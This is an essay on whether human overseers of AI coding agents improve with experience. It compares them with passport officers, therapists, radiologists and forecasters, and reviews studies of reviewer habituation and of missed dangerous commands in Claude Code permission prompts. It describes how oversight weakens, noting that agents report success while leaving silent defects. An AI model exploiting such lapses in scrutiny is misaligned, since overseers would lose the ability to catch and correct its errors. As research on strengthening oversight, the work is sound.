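| Are there cues? | Usually, where code and description differ | Often, but many appear only in the original papers | Yes for flaws in method, few for whether the idea will succeed |
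| Can someone establish the truth? | Yes, by running the tests | Yes for most individual claims, less clearly for emphasis | Only in part |
| For which outputs? | All | Few, unless someone checks | Only plans that someone carries out |
| How soon? | Within minutes | Within hours, if someone checks | Often after years |
| Is the missed cue clear? | Usually, from the test that failed | Yes, by comparing the claim with the paper | Rarely |

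The function offers the best conditions for learning, provided that the overseer judges it before seeing the test results. Otherwise, the results reveal any defects and the overseer has nothing left to detect. Because the tests catch every defect, this job hardly needs an overseer in everyday work. It is useful as practice because the overseer quickly learns whether each judgement was right, including the approvals.

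If we remove the test for refunds, the task remains well understood, but the overseer who approves the faulty function sees every test pass. Unless someone tells them about the mistake, they may become more confident in the way they reviewed it. So a task with clear answers can still teach badly if overseers don't find out what they missed.

The literature summary often has this problem too. Suppose an agent writes that a drug reduced deaths, when the trial found only that it reduced hospital admissions. Anyone who opens the paper can see the error. But the summary reads smoothly, and if neither the overseer nor later readers open the paper, nobody discovers the error. An invented reference is much easier to discover, because a reader who looks for the paper cannot find it. An overseer who relies on readers' complaints may therefore become good at spotting invented references but remain poor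 at spotting exaggerated findings.

The manager can improve this job by having a second person check a random sample of claims against the papers and show the overseer what they missed. Finding omitted papers takes a separate literature search, because checking the papers the agent included won't reveal them. How much emphasis each finding deserves is partly a matter of opinion, so feedback on it may mainly teach the overseer what the second person prefers.

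With the research plan, even a diligent manager cannot supply most of the feedback. An overseer who approves four plans a year, each taking three years to carry out, will have approved 20 after five years but seen the results of only eight. They will never learn whether the plans they rejected would have worked. Approved plans may also succeed because they received money and capable staff, or fail through bad luck, so even the eight results are weak evidence of whether the overseer judged well.

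How the manager defines the job affects whether an overseer can learn from it. Larrick and Feiler observe that a financial analyst can become expert at estimating what a company's shares are worth now, but can hardly become expert at predicting how their price will change. A research plan likewise has parts that someone can check today, such as whether the sample is large enough, whether there is a comparison group and whether the budget adds up. An overseer could practise on those and get reliable feedback, but this would not show that they could also recognise which research will turn out to be important.

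For the rest, the overseer can draw on what other people have learned. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn treatments from the findings of thousands of earlier studies, so they don't have to discover them by trial and error. A reviewer of research plans can similarly study why past projects failed, including those that ended before they took the job. The reviewer would still need to practise applying that knowledge to cases with known outcomes, because reviewing new plans would rarely show them whether they had applied it correctly.

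## What people learn in fields where feedback is sparse or noisy

People in many jobs make thousands of similar judgements without reliably finding out which ones were wrong. Researchers have studied a few of these jobs closely enough to see whether people become more accurate over the years.

Feedback is sparse when people learn few of the outcomes of their judgements, and noisy when the outcomes they see depend on much besides those judgements. Passport officers mostly get sparse feedback and psychotherapists get noisy feedback, and the two problems need different remedies.

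### Passport officers

A passport officer has to decide whether a photo shows the person who presents it. This resembles reviewing an agent's output, because most photos are genuine, a false one can look much like a genuine one, and an officer who accepts a false one may never find out. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. They averaged eight years and seven months in the job, and ranged from recent recruits to officers with more than twenty years' experience.

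In one test, 30 officers sat at their desks while students came up one at a time and handed over a numbered card. The officer typed in the number, and a laptop displayed a photo for ten seconds. About half the time the photo showed the student, and otherwise it showed a similar-looking student. The students didn't know which photo had appeared, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer.

The officers accepted 14% of the false photos and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Treated as a catch rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, these results give a d′ of about 2.6, which is far better than guessing. But the test was easier than the real job. The photos were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each impostor from a small and varied group of students, whereas a real fraudster can look for a close resemblance.

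Officers with longer service were no more accurate. The correlation between length of service and accuracy was −0.24, which could easily have arisen by chance (0 means no relationship, and −1 or 1 a perfect one).

Two years later, the researchers gave 27 officers and 38 untrained students 84 pairs of photos, some of them from current passports and driving licences. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The officers did better in only one of the four conditions, when a new photo and an official one showed the same person, and they took much longer to decide. Both groups were now more likely to reject a genuine pair (29%) than to accept a false one (11%). On a standard face-matching test, 30 officers averaged 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general population. Length of service did not predict accuracy on either test.

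Each of these samples was small. With 30 officers, the correlation of −0.11 on the standard test is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.27, so experience could still help a little. The study also compared different officers at one time rather than following them through their careers. If the best officers tended to be promoted and leave, experience would look less useful than it is. The students were about 27 years younger on average, which could hide a benefit of experience if face matching gets worse with age. Still, three tests showed no sign that the work had taught officers to match faces, and a large benefit seems unlikely.

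White and colleagues point out that the officers rarely learn whether they were right. The officers may also not realise how hard the task is, because everyone recognises familiar faces so easily. This explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it because it did not vary feedback.

Officers' accuracy varied far more than experience could explain. On a test where guessing would have scored 50%, some made no mistakes while others scored below 70%. An employer might credit an excellent officer's skill to twenty years of service, although the officer could have been just as good on the first day. People could easily make the same mistake about an experienced overseer of AI agents.

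*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* comes even closer to supervising an agent, because it tested passport officers who check a machine's work. The software lists faces from a database that resemble an applicant's, and the officer decides whether any of them belongs to the applicant. The officers checked about 60 lists a day, or more than 13,000 in a year of 220 working days. On a test made from real passport photos, they made errors on about half the lists and did no better than untrained students.

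### Adding feedback to face matching

If a lack of feedback holds officers back, supplying it should help. *Feedback training for facial image comparison* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 84 students, who each judged 40 difficult pairs of faces. After every answer, half the students saw a message saying whether they were right, with the two faces still on the screen. The other half looked at the faces for just as long without a message.

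| | First eight pairs | Last eight pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with feedback | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| Accuracy without feedback | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Sensitivity d′ with feedback | 2.56 | 3.68 |
| Sensitivity d′ without feedback | 2.99 | 3.00 |

The exercise took about ten minutes. Sensitivity rose in the feedback group, and the researchers found no sign that a change of threshold explained the gain in accuracy. But the students who got feedback happened to start lower, so their rise of about ten points probably overstates the benefit. The final gap of 6.6 points between the groups is a more cautious estimate.

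Students who practised without feedback did not improve, which fits the researchers' findings on passport officers. The feedback never identified which feature students had misjudged, but they could look at the faces again and try to work it out.

In a further experiment, the researchers screened 1,440 students and chose 56 who were very good at matching faces and 56 who were poor. Each judged 168 pairs, with or without feedback, and then took a different test without feedback. The new test used internet photos, with varied lighting, expressions and cameras, of British public figures whom the Australian students did not know.

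Among the poor matchers, those who had trained with feedback averaged a d′ of 1.45 on the new test, against 1.16 for those who had trained without it. Feedback made no clear difference among the good matchers, who averaged 1.63 with it and 1.70 without it. They may already have been close to the limit of what anyone could tell from the photos.

Face matching therefore offers cues that people can learn, but officers mostly lack the feedback to learn them. Training with feedback made up part of the deficit, at least for weaker performers. But the participants were students, they took the new test straight after training, and nobody checked whether the benefit lasted. Impostors are also much rarer in real life than in these experiments. *You shall not pass*, which varied how often the faces failed to match, found that people shifted their threshold for calling a pair a mismatch when mismatches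 were rare.

Instruction can fail to improve skills that feedback does improve. Nearly all the passport officers had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces part by part, with no visible benefit. Towler (2021) found that training helped most when the features that distinguish people were clearly visible, and did not help when it taught people to rely on uninformative features. A checklist for reviewing agents' work could fail in the same way if its author never checked which signs predict defects.

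### Psychotherapists

Psychotherapists often learn how their patients are doing, but this feedback is hard to interpret. A patient may recover because of the therapy, because a crisis has passed, or because a new medicine has started to work. Even a skilled therapist will have some patients who get worse.

*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed the same therapists as they gained experience, which avoids the main weakness of the passport study. It used records from 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at the counselling centre of a large American university. The centre assigned patients mainly by therapist availability, so experienced therapists did not systematically receive the hardest cases. Before every session, patients answered 45 questions about their symptoms, relationships and work or study, and therapists could see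 the scores at any time.

Therapy generally worked well, with patients improving by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, but therapists did not get better with experience. Their patients' average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations for each year of experience (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.021). This tiny decline is equivalent to one fewer successful outcome a year among 148 patients. It remained when the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted, how many patients therapists had and how much earlier training they had.

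About 39% of therapists had an upward trend, though many of those trends could be luck, because half the therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the records. In 2022, Germer and colleagues repeated Goldberg and colleagues' analysis on other data and found largely no association between experience and outcome. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* reports a similar result for online treatment of depression. In one trial, the number of clients a therapist had treated made almost no difference to how much the next client improved, and in another, clients of more experienced therapists improved slightly less.

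We can use the figures from Goldberg and colleagues to estimate how much the noise would hide from an individual therapist. Patients' improvement varied with a standard deviation of 1.10. Suppose a therapist became noticeably more effective, so that the average patient improved by an extra 0.2 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of patients needed both before and after it would be about:

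n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 1.10² / 0.2² ≈ 474

The busiest therapist in the study had 360 patients in all, so even a therapist who studied every score could hardly tell whether a new approach was working. The researchers could estimate the average trend precisely only because they pooled data from thousands of patients.

The therapists might have been improving in ways that patients' scores did not show. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* offers some evidence against this. The researchers rated 29 therapists in standardised role-plays, so differences between real patients could not affect the ratings. More experienced therapists did not get higher ratings. The correlation between experience and ratings was negative (−0.33), though this could be due to chance. The study was small, but it suggests that noise may not only hide improvement from researchers but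 also stop therapists from improving.

In the study by Goldberg and colleagues, one outcome did improve as therapists gained experience. The odds that a patient would leave after only one or two sessions fell by about 2% a year. A patient who stops coming is a quicker and clearer signal than a gradual change in a questionnaire score, which may be why therapists learned more about keeping patients than about helping them recover. However, the effect was very small, and the study did not test this explanation.

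Access to scores did not correct the deficit. Therapists could see from the scores how a patient was doing but not what they should have done differently, and they were free to use the scores as they saw fit. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that therapists might learn more by rehearsing difficult conversations, practising with actors who play patients, and setting small goals based on what happened in particular cases. Some therapists may improve when their employer provides a clearer system of feedback, but there is no consensus on what works best. Yet in a survey of more than 4,000 therapists over 20 years, which Goldberg and colleagues cite, most felt that they had grown professionally.

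### Lie detection

Police officers, judges and job interviewers spend much of their working lives deciding whom to believe. If repetition alone taught people to recognise lies, they should be much better at it than students. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying, without special equipment or training. On average, they were correct 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised only 47% of lies and 61% of truths, and their average d′ was 0.24. The programmers who judged assertions in the study by Kaufman and colleagues had a d′ of about 0.6, which is still weak.

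Nineteen of the studies gave experts and non-experts the same statements to judge. Across 20 such comparisons, the experts did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.105 worse to 0.055 better. So if professional experience helps with these tasks at all, it helps very little. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) reached the same conclusion from 108 studies with 16,537 participants, and also found that confidence did not predict accuracy.

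Experience may affect how suspicious people are. Bond and DePaulo found that, across all the studies, experts believed 52% of statements and non-experts 56%. But the studies that tested both groups on the same statements found no reliable difference, so the gap may come from the kinds of statement that experts happened to judge.

Aamodt and Custer warn that the experiments left out much of what helps real investigators. A detective can compare a suspect's story with other people's accounts, notice that it doesn't make sense, or press for an answer to a question the suspect avoided. The participants usually saw a short recording of a stranger who had little to lose. The results are therefore more relevant to judging people from how they behave and speak than to whether detectives learn to investigate well.

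*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people fail to detect lies mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly. It combined several sets of studies to compare the behaviour that people associate with lying with the behaviour that actually accompanies it. The two overlapped considerably, and people rarely relied on the wrong cues. Lie detection therefore mainly fails Kahneman and Klein's first condition, valid cues. Professionals also often never discover whether someone lied, which could explain why they don't improve, but the weakness of the cues is a more basic problem.

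The evidence on training fits this explanation. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained and untrained groups. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, training improved detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations but recognition of truths by only 0.06. Trained people probably gained some real skill, since they caught more lies without wrongly doubting more truths.

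Feedback alone improved lie detection only slightly, as did teaching people to watch gestures or listen to the voice. Training worked better when it taught people to examine what someone said. This is a useful hint for overseers, because the tone of an agent's summary may reveal as little about a defect as a liar's face does about a lie. The code, its tests and its results usually contain better evidence.

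### What more cases can and cannot repair

Neither the therapists nor the passport officers improved, but more cases would affect the two groups differently. To see why, suppose half of an agent's functions that rely on an outside service are defective, compared with one in ten of its other functions. An overseer who learned this would know which functions to check more closely.

If the overseer learned the truth about every function, they would need to see about 17 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Now suppose that the feedback is noisy, and three verdicts in ten are wrong at random. Some sound functions would appear defective and some defective ones sound, so the apparent defect rates would be:

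with an outside service: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%

without one: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34%

The real difference of 40 percentage points now appears as 16, and the overseer would need about 145 functions of each kind to detect it. This is more than eight times as many, but a busy overseer might review that many in a few months. People are unlikely to keep such a tally in their heads, so somebody should write the verdicts down.

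Suppose instead that every verdict is correct, but the overseer receives verdicts on only one function in 20, chosen at random. They would need to review about 340 functions of each kind to receive 17 verdicts on each kind. Reviewing more functions still helps, because the missing outcomes resemble the ones the overseer sees.

Reviewing more functions stops helping if overseers never learn whether the ones they approved were defective. They could approve another 10,000 and still have no evidence about which kind of defect they miss. A passport officer who unknowingly accepts impostors is in roughly the same position. Fixing this requires someone to track down the missing outcomes.

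Noise averages out only if it is random and the underlying pattern stays the same. If users blame the outside service for every problem, more reports will make the overseer more confident in a mistaken rule. If the agent changes after the overseer has seen 70 functions of each kind, the next 75 may follow a different pattern.

### Mammography

Radiologists who read screening mammograms look at breast X-rays from women without symptoms and decide whom to recall for further tests. They usually get feedback within weeks on the women they recall, because more images or a tissue sample show whether there is cancer. If a radiologist misses a cancer, the woman gets a reassuring letter, and the cancer may be found only a year or two later, perhaps at another hospital.

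A clinic can make this feedback more complete by running an audit that links every reading with later diagnoses. The radiologist can then return to the original image and see what they missed. Some cancers were not visible in the original image, so the audit also contains a little noise. Hindsight makes this worse, because a faint shadow can look obvious to someone who knows that a tumour grew there. The clinic could check more fairly by mixing the old image with normal ones and having colleagues judge them all without knowing the outcomes.

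Even an audit gives a radiologist limited feedback, because cancers are rare. Suppose a radiologist reads 2,000 mammograms a year, five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the radiologist catches 80% of cancers. In a typical year, ten of the women will have cancer and the radiologist will miss two. After five years, the audit will cover about 50 cancers, and the margin of error on the radiologist's catch rate will still be about 11 percentage points either way, so only a large improvement would show up clearly.

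The same radiologist will read nearly 2,000 mammograms a year from women who do not have cancer, and so gets plenty of quick feedback on unnecessary recalls. The radiologist could learn from this lopsided feedback to recall fewer women. That would reduce false alarms, but the radiologist would also miss more cancers and be no better at telling which women have the disease.

An audit fills the gaps in a radiologist's feedback, but feedback on missed cancers is still slow and scarce. Radiologists can see many more cancers by practising on old mammograms with known outcomes.

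### Weather forecasters

Someone who forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow finds out the next day. This happens after every forecast, including those for days when the forecaster expected nothing unusual. Forecasters also can't make their predictions come true, as the waiter could, because a forecast doesn't change the weather.

The feedback is still somewhat noisy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may have been reasonable. But a forecaster who says 70% on 100 days can check whether it rained on about 70 of them. Luck would usually move the total by no more than nine days either way, so a habit of exaggerating the chance of rain would soon become obvious. Weather forecasters are a textbook example of experts whose probabilities match what happens, which psychologists call good calibration.

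Good calibration is different from sensitivity. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say 30% every day and be perfectly calibrated without telling wet days from dry ones. A useful forecaster must also give higher chances on the days when it rains. Forecasters can check both against the daily record.

Weather forecasters now usually start with a computer model's output and decide whether to adjust it, so their work is a good comparison for supervising an agent. Every day they can compare the model's forecast and their own version with the actual weather. This shows them when an adjustment helped and when it did harm. It also shows them when they should have adjusted the forecast but did not, which an agent's overseer rarely finds out.

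Forecasters don't get good feedback on every kind of weather. Tornadoes are rare, and some touch down where nobody sees them, so a forecaster may become expert at predicting rain without becoming equally good at predicting tornadoes.

### How supervising agents compares

The table compares these fields with agent supervision on well-understood tasks. Agent supervision has two rows because overseers don't always find out the answer, even when a task has a clear one.

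| Field | Delay | Completeness | Noise in the outcomes | Frequency of errors | Stability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport checks | Often endless | Very low for accepted photos | Low if the truth comes out | Impostors are rare | Fairly stable, but fraudsters adapt |
| Psychotherapy | Weeks or months | High if patients report their progress | High | Many patients do not improve, for many reasons | Varies with each patient |
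| Lie detection | Often endless | Low | Low if the truth comes out, but the cues are weak | Varies with the setting | Liars can adapt |
| Mammography with an audit | Weeks for recalls, often years for misses | High | Moderate | Fewer than one in 100 women has cancer | Fairly stable |
| Daily rain forecasts | About a day | Nearly complete | Moderate, but averages out quickly | Rain is common in many places | Stable, apart from the seasons |
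| Agent supervision, everyday | Minutes for visible failures, months or for ever for silent defects | Low for silent defects | Low once someone identifies the defect | Common on difficult tasks | Can change with each new model |
| Agent supervision, every output checked | Minutes or hours | Complete, if the checks are thorough | Low | Common on difficult tasks | Can change with each new model |

When defects are silent, the feedback from everyday supervision is more like that in passport checking than in weather forecasting. Thorough checks bring it much closer to forecasting. Agents' many mistakes then help the overseer learn, because an overseer could see more defects in a week than a radiologist sees cancers in a year. Checking, however thorough, cannot help as much in therapy, where outcomes depend on many things besides the treatment, or in lie detection, where the cues are weak.

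The results from passport officers may understate how much feedback could help overseers. Matching faces relies largely on perception, and people struggle to explain why two photos show the same person. A defect in code usually has an explanation that the overseer can apply when reviewing the next function, so one correction may teach more than being told whether one face match was right.

Overseers can also create evidence. A passport officer with two photos can only keep looking at them, but an overseer can run the function with a refund and check the result. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* concludes that lie detection is easier to improve by making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently than by teaching people about cues. An overseer can similarly choose an input that makes a faulty function give an obviously wrong answer.

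Overseers have a harder job in other ways. In most of the face-matching tests, nobody suggested an answer, whereas an agent normally reports that it has finished and that everything works. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* examined how labelling two faces as a match or a mismatch affects people's judgements. People were generally less accurate when the label was wrong than when it left the question open. An overseer may therefore judge an agent's code less accurately with the agent's summary than without it.

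The agent may also change. Faces, tumours and rain clouds look much as they did ten years ago, so a lesson about them that takes years to learn can still be useful afterwards. But a company may replace the model behind its agent several times in ten years, so an overseer who took a year to learn one model's typical mistakes might have only a few months left to use the lesson.

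## What everyday supervision of agents teaches

Nobody arranges feedback for most overseers. They approve or reject what the agent produces, and hear about their mistakes only if something breaks. Records of this work show that as people gain experience, they approve more readily and leave the agent alone for longer. It is much harder to tell from these records whether they also catch a larger share of errors.

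### How 400 reviewers changed

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed reviewers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and collaborate on code. A coding agent can submit a finished change as a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to a project. A reviewer can then approve it, request changes or comment. From public records covering about seven months of 2025, the researchers selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. These reviewers had written 11,429 reviews in total, though the typical reviewer had written only 17.

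The researchers sorted the reviews by how much experience the reviewer had at the time, and divided them into ten groups.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

About 61% of the earliest reviews and 52% of the latest neither approved the code nor requested changes, so the low approval rates don't mean that reviewers rejected most of it. Part of the rise in approvals came from reviewers giving a verdict more often.

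The table may also exaggerate how much a typical reviewer changed, because people who wrote hundreds of reviews may dominate the latest tenth. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews is safer, and it shows that the average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%, which is very unlikely to be chance. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

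The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time the request spent waiting, so it does not show that reviewers spent longer reading the code.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects to find out whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about ten percentage points higher than that. General leniency would have raised both rates, so agents' code, or how reviewers treated it, must have changed.

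This comparison tracks calendar months, not individual reviewers' experience. Only 26 people had reviewed enough agent-written code in both periods to compare each person's earlier and later reviews. The fall in approvals of human-written code also needs its own explanation, and the July figures for such code are based on only 207 reviews.

### Justified trust or declining scrutiny

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that agents deserved more trust, had too much to review and cleared the backlog by approving, or become habituated and stopped looking closely. They favour habituation, possibly made worse by workload, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had only gained trust would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly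 as before.

Comments are a poor measure of how carefully someone inspects work, which weakens this argument. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment. If agents began making fewer mistakes, reviewers who stayed just as careful would approve more and comment less. This change would be largest among reviewers who happened to see the biggest improvement in the agents' work.

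An invented example shows how much we can't learn from the records. Suppose a reviewer writes two comments on every output they flag and none on those they approve. Here are 100 early reviews and three possible versions of 100 later ones.

| | Early | Later, better agent | Later, less suspicious reviewer | Later, more skilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 40 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
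| Defects caught | 24 | 15 | 21 | 28 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 12 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Defects approved | 16 | 10 | 19 | 12 |
| **Outputs approved** | **64** | **70** | **70** | **70** |
| **Comments per review** | **0.72** | **0.60** | **0.60** | **0.60** |

GitHub's records contain only the two rows in bold, which are the same in all three later versions. The reviewer may have become more skilled, raised their flagging threshold, or not changed.

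Yu and colleagues tried to rule out improvement in the agents, but they had no measure of code quality. The size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but code can become more reliable without changing in size. They also estimated, separately for each of 343 reviewers, whether approval depended more on experience or on the date, and experience seemed to matter more. But reviewers always gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate with 17 reviews.

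Yu and colleagues' best evidence that the reviewers themselves changed comes from people who reviewed more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by nine or ten percentage points for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which would be unlikely if only one agent had improved. However, the comparison used only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, ten of which involved a fourth agent, Cursor, whose approval rate fell. Yu and colleagues also note that the companies behind all four agents updated them during 2025.

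Reviewers are commenting less on code, whether or not it shows signs of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied pull requests in open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on code with signs of AI use as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on code without such signs. Some of the code without signs probably came from AI too, since many people leave no trace of using it.

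The decline may therefore have more to do with the amount of code than with repeated exposure to agents. Regular contributors typically submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, and their reviewers may not have had that much more time. Bodkin and colleagues see the decline as a sign of reduced attention, but warn that such changes do not prove that people understand the code less well.

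Even if reviewers did read less, they may have been right to do so. Suppose a thorough review takes half an hour and catches half of all defects, and each missed defect costs ten hours to repair. Reviewing an output is then worthwhile if:

share of outputs that are defective × 0.5 × 10 hours > 0.5 hours

This is true if more than 10% of outputs are defective. If a new model reduced that share from 15% to 5%, the overseer could reasonably stop reviewing every output, at least where no defect would do serious harm.

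The overseer, however, doesn't know the true share. Suppose it is still 15%, and a quarter of the missed defects surface later. The overseer catches defects in 7.5% of outputs and hears about defects in another 1.9%, so the agent appears to fail only 9.4% of the time. They decide thorough review is no longer worthwhile. From then on, they learn only of defects that surface on their own, in about 3.8% of outputs, and the agent seems to have improved further. Each step is sensible given what the overseer can see, but they end up trusting the agent too much.

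So whether a reviewer's trust is justified or their scrutiny is declining depends partly on facts about the code that neither the reviewer nor the researchers had. An overseer's belief that they have good reasons to trust the agent is not enough to tell which is happening.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Besides reviewing finished code, people supervise agents while they work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Yet more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by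 the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This could well be an improvement, because many developers approve actions without reading them closely. They lose little protection when they stop approving each one, and they can use the time to think about the agent's overall direction.

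But the interruption rate doesn't show what share of the agent's mistakes users catch, because nobody counted how often the agent went wrong without being interrupted. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of a new user's turns and the user stops it half the time. The interruption rate is then 5%. A year later, the same user gives it harder tasks, and it goes wrong in 30% of turns. If the user now stops it only three times in ten, the interruption rate rises to 9%, even though the share of mistakes caught falls from 50% to 30%. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible reason for the actual rise.

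Not all interruptions are corrections, either. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. The corrections probably concerned problems that were visible while the agent was working. Someone watching the agent write the billing function might stop it from editing the wrong file but never notice that refunds are missing.

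The analysis also groups people by how many sessions they have completed. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident programmers from the start than those who stop after 20, or may have had projects that suited the agent better. Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time to show that experience changed their behaviour.

A falling intervention rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's own classification of the sessions. The staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

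### Who notices a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people catch an error. 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

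Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with habituation. A better agent could explain the reviewers' rising approval rate, but not this decline, because every replaced command was dangerous.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who clicked through requests quickly may have reached 50 requests sooner and would have missed the command anyway. Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the later testers may just have become less willing to refuse any command. The testers were not protecting their own projects, which could have made all of them less careful. Anthropic published the results when it announced an automatic replacement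 for these requests, so it had an interest in showing that people approve them carelessly.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence that people aren't paying attention. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of these rejections must reflect a change of mind or taste, but people clearly don't approve everything. They may have learned that reading plans is usually worth the effort and reading individual requests usually isn't. That would be a sensible use of limited attention, but it would leave them unprepared for the rare harmful request.

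The experiment gives no sign that repeated approvals train people to notice danger, though it covers single sessions rather than months of work, and approving a command is a different task from reviewing code. In the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agent tools also did not predict who caught defects.

### Why practice alone may not help

Psychologists had studied the same problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation complacency, in which people monitor an automatic system less closely than they should and so miss its failures. In a typical experiment, a person steers a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system checks the engine for faults. The person must also notice any faults the system misses.

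Complacency appeared when people had manual tasks to do at the same time as the automated one, and the tasks competed for their attention. People often supervise agents under these conditions. A developer who starts an agent and then answers messages will naturally focus on the messages, because those need a reply and the agent seems to be working fine on its own.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". This is a strong reason to doubt that everyday supervision will correct complacency by itself. Someone who has overlooked an agent's errors for a year while busy with other things has mostly practised dividing their attention in a way that misses those errors.

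However, the claim is about simple practice, and people might still learn from practice that shows them the failures they missed. It also comes from research on systems that mostly worked well, whereas coding agents often fail. But if the failures overseers see are mostly obvious ones, they may learn to look closely only after an obvious failure.

Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss automation bias. People who use an imperfect automatic aid to make decisions may miss a problem because the aid does not point it out, or do something wrong because the aid recommends it. The overseer who approves the billing function because all its tests pass makes the first kind of error, and one who deletes a folder of customer records because the agent describes it as temporary makes the second. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, and that it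 affected teams as well as individuals. Telling reviewers to be more careful, or adding a colleague who sees the same reassuring summary, may therefore achieve little.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, so that no one person reviews too much of the agents' code. This might limit habituation and would spread the work. But if people can learn from reviewing when they get good feedback, rotation would give each reviewer less practice. Yu and colleagues also suggest having someone inspect long runs of approvals by the same reviewer, which would at least reveal some of the mistakes that reviewers never hear about.

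### What the records would need to contain

Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies keep much better records of the outputs that AI systems produce in research and development. For each output, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, how serious they were and whether someone found them during review, before release or afterwards. Linking each defect to the person who approved the output would show some of what that reviewer missed.

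Such records could still make a reviewer whose skill never changed seem to have improved, because their recent mistakes have had less time to surface. If one in ten undiscovered defects comes to light each month, people will have found about 47% of the defects in an output after six months, but only 10% after one month. The company can avoid this by counting only the defects found within, say, 90 days of each approval.

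The company also has to check a random sample of approved outputs thoroughly, to find defects that would never surface by themselves. The person who checks them should not know who approved them or when. The company should also check a sample of flagged outputs, as the reviewer first saw them, to find out how many were sound. It could then use the two samples together to estimate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and from those the sensitivity.

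This would be a lot of work, but the number of checks needed to study a large group of reviewers would be manageable. Suppose researchers took 1,000 reviews from the earlier halves of the 400 reviewers' records and 1,000 from the later halves, and checked the code in all of them. If one output in five were defective, each set would contain about 200 defective outputs. By the usual statistical standards, that would be enough to detect a rise in the average catch rate from 30% to about 44%, but not to show which reviewers had improved.

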